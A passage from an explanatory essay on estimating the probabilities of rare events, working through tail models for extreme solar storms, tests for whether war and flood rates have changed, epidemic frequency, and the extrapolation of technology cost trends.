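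The paper contained estimates of 1.5%, 3%, 8.5%, 12% and 85%, but Riley chose to give only the 12% in the conclusion. The press repeated that figure without his caveats, and *Wired* ran the headline "1 in 8 Chance of Catastrophic Solar Megastorm by 2020".

### Three kinds of tail

The part of a probability distribution that covers the largest and rarest events is its tail. Forecasters have mostly tried three shapes for storms:

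- In a power-law tail, each doubling of strength divides the number of storms by the same factor.
- In an exponential tail, each additional 100 nT divides the number by the same factor.
- In a lognormal tail, the logarithm of the strength follows a bell curve. The number of storms falls more slowly than in an exponential tail but eventually faster than in any power law.

Suppose 65 storms a decade exceed 100 nT and a tenth of them exceed 250 nT. These rates are close to those in the modern record. A power law, an exponential curve, and a lognormal curve with a median of 100 nT can each match both numbers exactly.

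| Storms expected per decade | Power law | Lognormal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 nT | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Above 250 nT | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Above 400 nT | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Above 600 nT | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Above 850 nT | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| Ten-year chance of at least one above 850 nT | 26% | 0.8% | 0.07% |

The curves predict about 12, 5 and 4 storms above 400 nT in six decades. A forecaster could hardly distinguish the last two curves by counting storms, yet their predictions differ by a factor of 12 at Carrington strength. Published estimates also diverge more for stronger storms. For a storm of about 600 nT, just beyond the 1989 record, the review *Extreme solar events* (2022) found waiting times from 25 to 60 years. For 850 nT, Riley's 12% corresponds to a wait of about 80 years, and other estimates run to thousands of years.

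### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a way to choose a tail without guessing its shape. The averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of the data behind them, and the theory provides a similar result for extremes. Above a high enough threshold u, the excess y of most distributions approaches a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

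P(strength > u + y, given strength > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the curve falls at first, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. If ξ is negative, storms have a maximum strength. The forecaster estimates ξ from the data, whereas Riley in effect assumed it was positive.

David Roodman applied the theory to storms in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He counted 373 storms above 100 nT from 1957 to 2014, treating readings within 48 hours of each other as one storm. A power law fitted by Riley's method gave a 17.6% chance of a Carrington-strength storm per decade, with a 95% interval of 9.4% to 31.8%. A generalized Pareto curve, which followed the downward bend in the data for the strongest storms, gave 0.33%, with an interval of 0.0% to 4.0%. Both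 estimates used the same storms and the same 850 nT threshold, so the fifty-fold gap comes from how each curve models the tail.

Roodman himself thought 0.33% per decade looked a bit low. At that rate, the chance of even one Carrington-strength storm in the 20 decades since the industrial revolution would have been under 7%.

Two years later, Roodman revised the estimate in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017), using the same storms and the same model of the tail. The formulas behind his original interval assumed a large sample, but he had only a few very strong storms. He generated millions of artificial datasets with known answers to see which methods recovered them. Most methods' 95% intervals contained the true value only 85–90% of the time. The likelihood ratio test performed best, and for the real storms it gave an interval of 0.0% to 11.6%. A separate correction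 for small-sample bias raised the central estimate to 0.70%. This was still far below Riley's estimate of 12%, but the top of Roodman's interval now almost reached it.

Other researchers have used extreme value theory and reached different conclusions. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fits data from the same years as Roodman, using only readings above 250 nT, and finds a maximum possible strength of about 851 nT. Taken literally, this makes the 1859 Carrington event, estimated at 850 nT, the worst case and puts the chance of a 900 nT storm at zero. The paper treats the match with the 1859 estimate as support, but the match is fragile because newer reconstructions put the Carrington storm above that limit.

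*Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares* (Elvidge and Angling, 2016) analyzes X-rays from flares rather than the strength of magnetic storms. It finds that a Carrington-like flare occurs about once in 100 years, or possibly as often as once in 30. Once in 100 years is nearly 10% per decade, so extreme value theory doesn't necessarily produce low probabilities. A large flare may not cause a large magnetic storm, because the cloud of plasma released with it can miss the Earth.

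### Comparing tails on the same data

Researchers can compare tails by their likelihoods, as with the models of Parkfield's earthquakes. For each storm, they take the ratio of its probabilities under the two curves. The test adds the logarithms of these ratios over all storms and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce. In the table above, a storm of 150 nT is about 1.2 times as probable under the exponential curve as under the power law, but the 1989 storm is about 5.9 times as probable under the power law. The 1989 storm is therefore enough to offset roughly eleven storms of 150 nT in the total, so a single extreme storm can have a large effect on the result.

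Riley and Jeffrey Love, a geophysicist at USGS, used such tests when they redid the forecast in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017). They also measured how well each curve fitted and resampled the data to obtain intervals, which the 2012 paper had lacked. The estimated ten-year chance of a storm like the Carrington event was 10.3% with a power law (95% interval 0.9% to 18.7%) and 3.0% with a lognormal (0.6% to 9.0%). The choice of tail accounts for the difference between the central estimates, but the intervals overlap so much that a true value of 5% would be consistent with either.

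They also tested stationarity, because solar activity rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years and some cycles are stronger than others. They wrote that their forecasts might be upper limits if the recent decline in activity continued. The cycle could substantially affect a forecast that covers only part of it. *Extreme Space-Weather Events and the Solar Cycle* (Owens, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) found in a 150-year record that storms of all sizes are more frequent around the cycle's peak. Kataoka's estimate, cited in *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts*, is 4–6% for a decade, depending on the cycle's maximum sunspot number. Much of the cycle's effect averages out over ten years, and the remaining range is small compared with the differences between forecasts that assume different tails.

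In *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019) decisively rejected a power law for storm strength and found an exponential tail acceptable. They also replaced the Poisson process for storm timing with a renewal model in which the waits between storms follow a Weibull distribution. Unlike the hazard rate for a fault that builds up strain, the fitted rate falls with time since the last storm, so storms tend to cluster. They estimated a 0.92% probability of a Carrington-like storm in 2018–2027, with a 95% interval of 0.46% to 1.87%. The same model gives 3.33% for the first decade after 1859.

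They attribute the gap between their figure and Riley's 12% partly to the more flexible timing model and partly to the exponential tail. But the timing model raises the estimate. Their fitted parameters imply an average wait of about 2,000 years between Carrington-strength storms, and a Poisson process with that average would give only 0.5% a decade. The thinner, steeply falling tail therefore accounts for the whole drop from 12% and also offsets the increase from the timing model.

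### What older storms add

The Dst index covers only a few solar cycles. *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles* (Chapman, Horne and Watkins, 2020) extends the record back to 1868 with the aa index, which comes from observatories in Britain and Australia. Single aa readings are too coarse to measure the strongest storms, so the researchers averaged the top 0.5% of readings in each year. This average tracked the year's strongest Dst value well enough in the years covered by both indices that they could convert one into the other. Six of the 150 years had a storm above 500 nT. The researchers estimated the strongest storm expected in 151 years at 809 nT, with a range of 663 to 955 nT, so a Carrington storm of 850 nT fits the same pattern as the others. They estimated the chance of such a storm at 0.7% a year, or about 7% a decade.

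Chapman and colleagues also found an exponential tail, so the type of tail cannot explain why their figure is more than seven times that of Moriña and colleagues. The two studies also differ little on storms of 500 nT, which occur about every 29 years in the Moriña model and every 25 years in the 150-year record. But the frequency of storms halves with every additional 57 nT in the Moriña fit, and with about every additional 100 nT in the Chapman fit. Over the 350 nT between a 500 nT storm and the Carrington event, the frequency therefore falls by a factor of about 70 in the Moriña fit and about 11 in the Chapman fit. The difference between their figures thus comes mainly from the data and how each group used them.

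Two lognormal estimates also disagree. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015) found in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* that a lognormal curve fitted the storms of 1957–2012 better than a power law. Their curve gave 1.13 storms of at least 850 nT per century, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 2.41. That rate implies about an 11% chance of such a storm in a decade, which is close to Riley's figure and well above the 3.0% that Riley and Love later got from a lognormal. Both lognormal estimates assume the same tail shape, so the remaining possible explanations for the difference are the selection of storms, the definition of the event and the fitting method.

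Adding older storms has tended to raise the estimates. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) extended the record back to the early 1900s and put the chance of a storm stronger than the 1989 storm at about 25% per solar cycle. This is roughly double the earlier odds, according to PreventionWeb's *The chance of storms just doubled*. Love fitted three models, and standard tests could not show which was best.

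The historical record also provides a direct check on the low estimates. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) reconstructs a storm of at least 834 nT and ranks it with those of 1859 and May 1921 as the three largest on record. Excluding the 1859 storm, because the count starts from it, two storms of about Carrington strength struck in the next 167 years. A constant rate of two in 167 years gives a probability of 11% a decade, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 35%. If Roodman's revised central estimate of 0.70% a decade were right, the chance of two or more such storms in that time would have been less than 1%. The Moriña model, which allows for bunching, gives a chance of about 3%.

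These are reconstructions, and the one for 1872 relies on a single station, so the count could be wrong. Even so, a count this high would be unlikely if the chance of such an event were below 1% a decade.

### How strong was the Carrington storm?

Forecasting another storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 requires an estimate of that storm's strength. An early reconstruction estimated 1,760 nT, and a later one estimated 850 nT. *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 964 nT, with a 68% range of 855 to 1,087 nT. Excluding the most extreme reading from the Colaba observatory in India lowered the median to 866 nT.

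The choice of threshold matters more when the tail is thinner. Raising it from 850 to 964 nT reduces the expected number of storms by about a third under Riley's power law, which would lower his 12% to 8%, and by about three quarters under the Moriña model. At 1,760 nT the forecasts differ widely. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) estimates one such storm in about 500 years, or 2% a decade, while Moriña and colleagues calculated 0.0005%.

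Estimates of how often a storm occurs depend on which feature is measured, even when modern instruments recorded the storm in full. The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 peaked at 412 nT. *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (2025) estimates, using extreme value theory, that a storm of that strength occurs once every 12.5 years, but one of that duration only once every 41 years.

### The case for the power law

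Riley had some reason to choose a power law, since solar flares follow one over a wide range of sizes and storms follow one up to about 300 nT. Beyond that point the storm distribution bends away from the power law, but the bend depends on a handful of storms and could be partly chance. The strong storms of 1872 and 1921 also suggest that fits to the modern record alone underestimate how often the largest storms happen.

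The argument against the power law is that a good fit to weak storms is little evidence of a good fit to strong ones. Riley's data on cloud speeds followed a straight line up to 2,000 km/s and then fell away from it. Love and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted the storms better, and Moriña and colleagues rejected the power law. The older storms are also better evidence for a higher rate than for a power law, because a lognormal or a gently falling exponential can also give a probability of 7–11% a decade. Riley's estimate of 12% may therefore be close to the truth even if the power law is wrong.

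Physics could help estimate how often the largest storms happen by showing how the Earth responds to a solar wind stronger than any in the storm record. *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms* (USGS, 2026) reports that storm strength rises less than proportionally with the solar wind's electric field. It estimates that a powerful solar cloud that missed the Earth in July 2012 would have caused a storm of about 495 nT, compared with an earlier estimate of 1,182 nT. This saturation favours a thinner tail in the distribution of storm strengths. But in the same model, a Carrington-strength storm requires a weaker electric field than several previous studies had assumed, which makes such a storm easier to produce.

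Part of the apparent saturation may also come from measurement error. Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* explains that spacecraft sample the solar wind far from where it meets the Earth's magnetic field, so the wind that arrives can differ from what they recorded. The highest readings therefore tend to be overestimates, which makes the Earth's response look weaker than it is. Space.com's 2026 report *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?* says that, if this is confirmed, once-in-a-thousand-year storms could have a greater impact than current estimates indicate.

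## Whether the rate of events is changing

The two storms of about Carrington strength since 1859 imply an 11% chance per decade only if their rate has been constant and stays constant. That assumption is reasonable for solar storms over several decades, because the Sun's activity cycle keeps repeating. It is harder to defend for wars, floods and epidemics, whose causes have changed greatly in the last century.

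If the rate varies with time, the forecaster can no longer multiply λ by the length of the window. The expected number of events, Λ, becomes the integral of the rate over the window:

Λ = ∫ λ(s) ds, from now to T years ahead

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−Λ)

The integral covers the future, where there are no data, so a forecaster has to choose both a trend for the past and a rule for how it continues. Forecasters who agree that the rate of some event has halved over the last 50 years, from 0.02 a year to 0.01, can still disagree about the chance of at least one event in the next 100 years. If the rate stays at 0.01, the chance is 63%. If it keeps halving every 50 years, Λ is 0.54 and the chance is 42%. If it goes back to 0.02, the chance is 86%.

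### Eighty quiet years

The evidence for a change is often just a long quiet spell. Suppose an event has happened once every 50 years on average and then doesn't happen for 80. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of 80 quiet years is exp(−80/50), or about 20%. The quiet spell would have to last about 150 years to be surprising at the 5% level.

The rate may still have changed. If it had fallen to a tenth of its old value, 80 quiet years would have had an 85% chance, about four times as likely as if the rate had not changed. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now give the fall a probability of 81%, which lowers their forecast for the next 50 years from 36% to 20%. Someone who had given the fall one chance in ten should now give it 32%, so two people can reason correctly from the same 80 years and still disagree about whether the rate fell.

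The 150-year test also misses most moderate changes. If the rate had halved, the chance of 150 quiet years would be only 22%.

### Tests for a trend or a break

With several events on record, analysts can test the dates themselves. Under a constant rate, the dates scatter evenly over the record, whatever the rate is. The Laplace test for a trend therefore compares the average date with the midpoint:

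U = (average date − L/2) / (L/√(12n))

L is the length of the record and n is the number of events. If the rate has not changed, U falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If the town's three floods in 300 years came in years 210, 250 and 290, their average is 250 and U = (250 − 150)/50 = 2.0. This is just significant, although the formula is rough for only three events.

A change-point test looks for an abrupt break instead of a gradual trend. It is simple if the analyst fixes the date beforehand. Under a constant rate, each flood has a one-in-three chance of falling in the last 100 of the 300 years, so all three fall there 3.7% of the time. Finding all three there is fair evidence of a change if the town had an independent reason to pick year 200, such as a record that the river shifted its course then. But if the town picked the last century because the floods were there, the relevant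 figure is the 26% chance that three random floods fall within some 100-year stretch.

An analyst looking for a change in the rate of events can try every possible break date, compare how well one rate and two rates fit, and keep the date with the largest improvement. The usual significance levels don't apply to a date chosen this way. By a standard approximation, if the analyst searches the middle 80% of a long record and tests the best date at the usual 5% level, the search will find a break about 49% of the time when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.7%, which would be strong evidence for a date fixed in advance, becomes about 12% after adjusting for the search. To correct for this, the analyst can repeat the whole search on simulated records with no change and count how often the best date improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real record.

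### The decline of war since 1945

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the world has gradually become more peaceful over several millennia. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), recounts that he called the period since the Second World War "the Long Peace" because wars between states had become rarer. Pinker also measured deaths relative to world population, which makes the decline steeper. Among the causes he proposed was a change in attitudes, from seeing war as natural to seeing it as unacceptable. Causes matter for the forecast because they give a reason to expect the decline to continue.

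The case for a falling rate looks strongest for wars between great powers. By one common count, there were eight in the 138 years from 1815 to 1953, or one every 17 years: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars and the Korean War. At a constant rate, the chance of going 73 years without another would be only about 1.5%. However, the list is open to dispute, and four of the eight wars came within 17 years of one another. Such clustering makes long gaps more common than they would be in a Poisson process. Several of the eight were also short, so their disappearance is limited evidence about wars on the scale of 1939–1945.

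For those very large wars, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argued that the quiet since 1945 is far too short to establish a change in the rate. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely. If such conflicts followed a Poisson process with that average gap, a 60-year period would have none about half the time.

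The 93-year average may overstate the normal wait, because the world had far fewer people for most of those two millennia. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll up to today's population, the average wait fell to 35 years, which gives 60 quiet years about an 18% chance. With either average, 60 quiet years would not be surprising at the 5% level. The scaling also makes the result depend on very doubtful numbers. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed an estimated 13 million people, which scales to about 390 million, well above the Second World War's scaled toll of 230 million. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the rebellion's true toll could be a tenth of the estimate.

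They also object to comparing average deaths before and after 1945, because the absence of one catastrophe can account for the difference. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the death tolls and estimated its shape parameter, ξ, at about 1.5. When ξ is above 1, the tail is so heavy that the curve has no finite mean. The real mean must be finite, since a war cannot kill more than the world's population, but the average of the recorded wars is a poor estimate of it. They estimate that the true mean for large conflicts is about two to three times the recorded one.

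*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested the long peace by simulation. It used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The simulations started from Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which wars begin as a Poisson process and their sizes follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that both parts fit the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above 7,061 deaths, the share of wars exceeding a given size had a slope of about −0.53, so doubling that size divided the number of wars above it by only 1.4, compared with 9 for doubling the strength of Riley's solar storms.

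Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939 and 5 from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars and drawing each war's size at random from the recorded sizes, so any quiet period was due to chance. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11% contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914–1939.

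The 62% figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the history. The long peace looks less ordinary if the break is fixed at 1940. If the rate had not changed, each of the 24 large wars would have a 35% chance of falling in the last 64 of the 181 years, and five or fewer would do so about 10% of the time. This result is still not significant, and it probably exaggerates the evidence for a change, because 1940 comes just after the most violent stretch of the record.

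Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last to count as a change. He extended the postwar pattern of one large war every 12.8 years until 95% of his simulated histories had more large wars than the extended pattern, which took about another 100 years. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might shorten it. Even with no large wars after 2003, the simulations would have reached the 95% mark only a few decades sooner. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ruled out that case, as it has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers.

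### Looking for the break

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort reanalysed the data Clauset had used in a University of Oslo blog post. Among the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths, he found that sizes changed most on 7 February 1965, when a phase of the Vietnam War began, rather than in 1945. The slope was −0.45 for the 37 wars before that date and −0.93 for the 14 from then on. Doubling the size therefore divided the number of wars by about 1.4 before 1965 and 1.9 afterwards.

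Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference and called it particularly convincing. But he had picked 1965 because the difference was greatest there, so that p-value is too small. His more general tests, which didn't assume a date, gave weaker results. One could not reject constancy, and another, tuned to detect a break, gave a p-value of 0.06. These results measure his evidence better, and they are much closer to the 0.12 that 0.007 would become after correcting for the search over dates.

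The published paper is more careful. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all 95 wars instead of just the tail. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives their formula for the share of wars with z battle deaths or fewer:

F(z) = [r / (1 + r)]^α, where r = ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ

The scale μ moves the whole curve towards larger or smaller wars, θ controls how fast the tail falls, and α adjusts the shape among smaller wars. The researchers first tested whether the series had been constant, found that it had not, and then estimated the date of the break. The best estimate was 1950, the year the Korean War began, but 1939 and 1965 were also likely. Hjort told the university magazine Apollon that the periods before and after the break clearly differ, even though the date of the break is uncertain.

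Other searches have found more than one break. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a wider set of conflicts and found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994. Both world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 changes, which suggests that the years after 1950 may be partly a return to normal after an exceptionally violent period. That is a weaker claim than that a new era of peace has begun.

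*Pi-Change* (2026) tries to reduce the hindsight problem by naming the two world wars as candidate breaks before the search. It recovers the two main breaks and drops several of the extra breaks that an ordinary search had selected. This is an improvement, but the candidates were not really independent of the data, because everyone already knew the world wars were unusually deadly.

### Why the war studies disagree

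The studies disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Clauset counted large wars, while Nygård and colleagues modelled wars of every size. In Hjort's blog post, fitted curves put the median war at 11,808 deaths before 1945 and 5,330 after. A change like that in ordinary wars can improve the fit of a two-period model without much affecting the number of very large wars. Clauset also assumed no change unless the evidence for one was strong. With so few large wars, his test had little power to detect a change, and he accepts that it can rule out only a dramatic one.

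Hjort and Clauset also measure war differently. Hjort found a significant decline in battle deaths per head of world population. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes every person adds equally to the violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Deaths per head are the right measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, but a fall in them is weak evidence that wars have become less likely.

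The estimated chance of a very large war in the coming century depends heavily on the choice of model. Clauset's model, which assumes an unchanging process, gives a 43% chance in 100 years of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. At the same rate, the chance in the 74 years left of this century is about 34%. By Hjort's figures, wars with more than 7,061 deaths began about 0.37 times a year after 1965, and with a slope of −0.93 only about one in 1,350 of them would reach 16.6 million. The 100-year chance is then about 2.7%. But the slope is estimated from only 14 wars, and its 95% interval runs from −0.51 to −1.47, which corresponds to 100-year chances from 51% down to 0.04%.

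| Assumption | Event | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant process since 1823 (Clauset) | 16.6 million battle deaths | 43% |
| Sizes since 1965 continue (from Hjort's figures) | 16.6 million battle deaths | 2.7% (0.04–51%) |
| Average waits since AD 1, raw counts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 50 million deaths | 25% |
| Average waits since AD 1, scaled to today's population (Cirillo and Taleb) | 50 million deaths, scaled | 62% |

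The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who also found no long-term decline, put the chance of a war with battle deaths above 1% of world population at about 13% in 100 years, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. That threshold is about 80 million deaths, nearly five times the battle deaths of the Second World War, so his estimate is not necessarily more hopeful than Clauset's 43%.

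The 2.7% figure also depends on the assumption that whatever changed around 1965 will last a century. Clauset points out that alliances can unravel and democracies can become autocracies. A forecaster who gave equal weight to a lasting change and to Clauset's constant process would get about 23%. The data can't determine those weights, so the forecast depends heavily on how convincing the forecaster finds the proposed causes of peace.

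### Whether stationarity is dead

Hydrologists have argued about the same choice with far more data. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) objected that engineers throughout the developed world still designed water systems as if rivers fluctuated "within an unchanging envelope of variability". The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure meant to last for decades. Milly and colleagues argued that human activity is changing the climate, so planners should no longer treat past floods as a reliable sample of future ones.

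Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015), they say that the climate has always been changing. They argue that stationarity is a property of a model, and that a stationary model can include long, slow swings. Itia, the blog of Koutsoyiannis's research group in Athens, argued in 2012 that such models can represent the recorded variations quite realistically. On this view, a forecaster should add a trend only if a known cause makes the change predictable. In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby made the related argument that the extra uncertainty in a model with a trend can outweigh its benefit.

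Fitting a trend can make a forecast worse. Suppose a river has 50 years of annual flood peaks, independent of one another and with no real trend, and an engineer wants to forecast the average peak 50 years from now. Using the average of the record gives a typical error of 0.14 standard deviations of the annual peaks. Fitting a straight line and extending it gives 0.74, about five times as much, because a small error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. The line gives the better forecast only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of the fitted slope, which here means a shift of more than about half a standard deviation over the 50 years of record.

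Slow natural swings can also be mistaken for trends. If each year's peak has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous year's, a test that assumes the years are independent will find a trend in about a quarter of long records that have none, instead of the intended 5%.

This supports Koutsoyiannis and his colleagues on trends that an analyst has merely noticed in a record, but it doesn't justify ignoring change when the cause is known. An engineer who knows that a city has paved half the basin can estimate the effect from physics and from other rivers, without relying on the slope of a short record. Milly and colleagues regard warming as a cause of this kind. For many rivers, though, forecasters don't know the size of warming's effect well, and sometimes don't even know its direction, so a wide range reflects their knowledge better than a single fitted line.

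### Epidemics

Research on epidemics offers a way to handle a changing rate without extrapolating it. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues compiled a global record of epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each as deaths divided by world population and by duration. The number of epidemics varied widely over the four centuries, but the distribution of their intensities kept roughly the same form, with a slowly falling power-law tail.

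The researchers could therefore let the frequency vary and keep the intensity distribution fixed. If F(x) is the probability that one epidemic has an intensity of x or less, the probability that a year with n epidemics has none more intense than x is F(x)ⁿ. Averaging this over the years, each with its own n, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly chance of an epidemic more intense than x. If one epidemic in 1,000 exceeds x, that chance is about 0.2% in a period with two epidemics a year and about 0.6% in a period with six. This method still assumes that the distribution of intensities is stationary, but the record gives that assumption some support.

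Marani and colleagues put the chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime at about 38%, and said it might double in the coming decades. The yearly chance could rise up to threefold. These figures are consistent because a 38% lifetime chance corresponds to an expected 0.48 such pandemics per lifetime, and tripling that number to 1.44 gives a lifetime chance of 76%.

This increase comes from separate estimates of how fast diseases are emerging from animals as people alter the environment, not from extending a trend in past epidemics. That supplies the known cause that the hydrologists ask for, but the forecast holds only if new outbreaks are as likely to become severe as the old ones were. Better vaccines and surveillance could lower that likelihood, and denser travel could raise it.

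## Extending a growth trend into the future

Forecasters of technology or economic growth often want to know when a quantity, such as the cost of a solar panel, the computing power used to train AI systems or the output of the world economy, will pass some threshold. To estimate the probability that the quantity will be past the threshold on a given date, they need a distribution of its possible values on that date. The probability is the share of the distribution that lies beyond the threshold.

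The central forecast comes from the growth rate and the choice of curve. The width of the distribution depends on how the forecaster assumes past errors arose, and this assumption gets much less attention.

### A fixed line or a random walk

Suppose a quantity has roughly tripled every year for ten years. On a scale where each unit is a tenfold increase, it has grown by about 0.5 units a year. Suppose the threshold of interest is 5.5 units above today's level, so that at the same pace the quantity will reach it in 11 years. The central forecast for ten years from now is then 0.5 units below the threshold, and the chance of reaching it by that time depends on how large the forecast errors are likely to be.

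One model treats the trend as a fixed line with noise around it:

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Here y is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity, μ is the yearly growth, and e is a random error with a standard deviation of σ. A bad year has no effect on the next, because the quantity always returns to the trend line.

The other model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's growth is μ plus a random shock n, again with standard deviation σ. Nothing pulls the quantity back to its old path, so a bad year lowers every later value too.

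Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate the random walk's forecast error into two parts. Over τ future years the shocks add up to a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the growth rate from only m past steps, and that error grows with every year of extrapolation, which adds σ²τ²/m. The total is

variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.2, m = 10 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.89. The shortfall of 0.5 is then only 0.56 standard deviations, and the chance of being past the threshold is about 29%.

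For the fixed line, the standard regression formula applied to eleven yearly readings gives a variance of 0.04 × (1 + 1/11 + 15²/110), or about 0.125. The standard deviation is therefore 0.35, so the shortfall is 1.41 standard deviations and the chance is about 8%.

| Years ahead | Fixed line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 29% |
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 69% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

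Both models give the same median date, so a forecaster who quoted only "50% in 11 years" would hide the disagreement. The random walk makes early arrival more likely and late arrival more likely too. (It can also cross the threshold and fall back, so the chance of having crossed at some point is slightly higher than the table gives, by less than two percentage points at ten years.)

The comparison sets σ to 0.2 in both models, but σ measures the scatter of the readings around the line in the fixed-line model and the scatter of the yearly changes around their average in the random walk. If the fixed line were true with a scatter of 0.2, the yearly changes would have a standard deviation of 0.28, because each change includes the errors of two readings. But ten years of a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 will typically scatter by about 0.19 around the best-fitting line.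 An analyst who fitted a line to such a record would see a good fit, report nearly the same σ, and publish a forecast that was much too confident.

The correlation between successive yearly changes can help distinguish the models. It is −0.5 for variation around a fixed line, where an unusually large rise tends to precede a small one, and zero for a random walk. But with ten changes, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test will often fail to distinguish them. Most of Farmer and Lafond's data series were also much too short for formal tests, so they tested the forecasts instead.

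### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

A hindcast is a forecast made from data up to a past date and then compared with what followed. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated the growth rate and the noise from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Many overlapped, so the researchers judged the results against simulated datasets that overlapped in the same way.

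The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The best-fitting explanation was that good and bad years tend to come in runs. After the researchers allowed for this with a single correlation parameter for all 53 technologies, the predicted spread of errors matched the observed one out to 20 years. In the worked example, the same correction would raise 29% to about 34%. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes the researchers could test properly, which suggests that growth rates had been fairly stable.

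They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for persistent shocks, the same formula gives 1.3%. Even with 33 years of data, a 2030 price about 2.8 times higher or lower than the central forecast would be one standard deviation away.

This is unusually good support for a trend forecast, because the researchers checked the width of the distribution as well as its centre. But they chose the 53 technologies using the full records, including the years being forecast, which makes the method look better than it is. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave it out. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic about progress,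 although few of the records were long enough to test that far.

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and several other laws on a very similar set of technologies. According to the summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law produced the best forecasts and Moore's law was not far behind. Farmer and Lafond call the result roughly a tie, and note that Nagy's group used fixed trend lines, which made their short-term forecasts less accurate. A fixed line assumes that a cost now above the trend will drop straight back to it.

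A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

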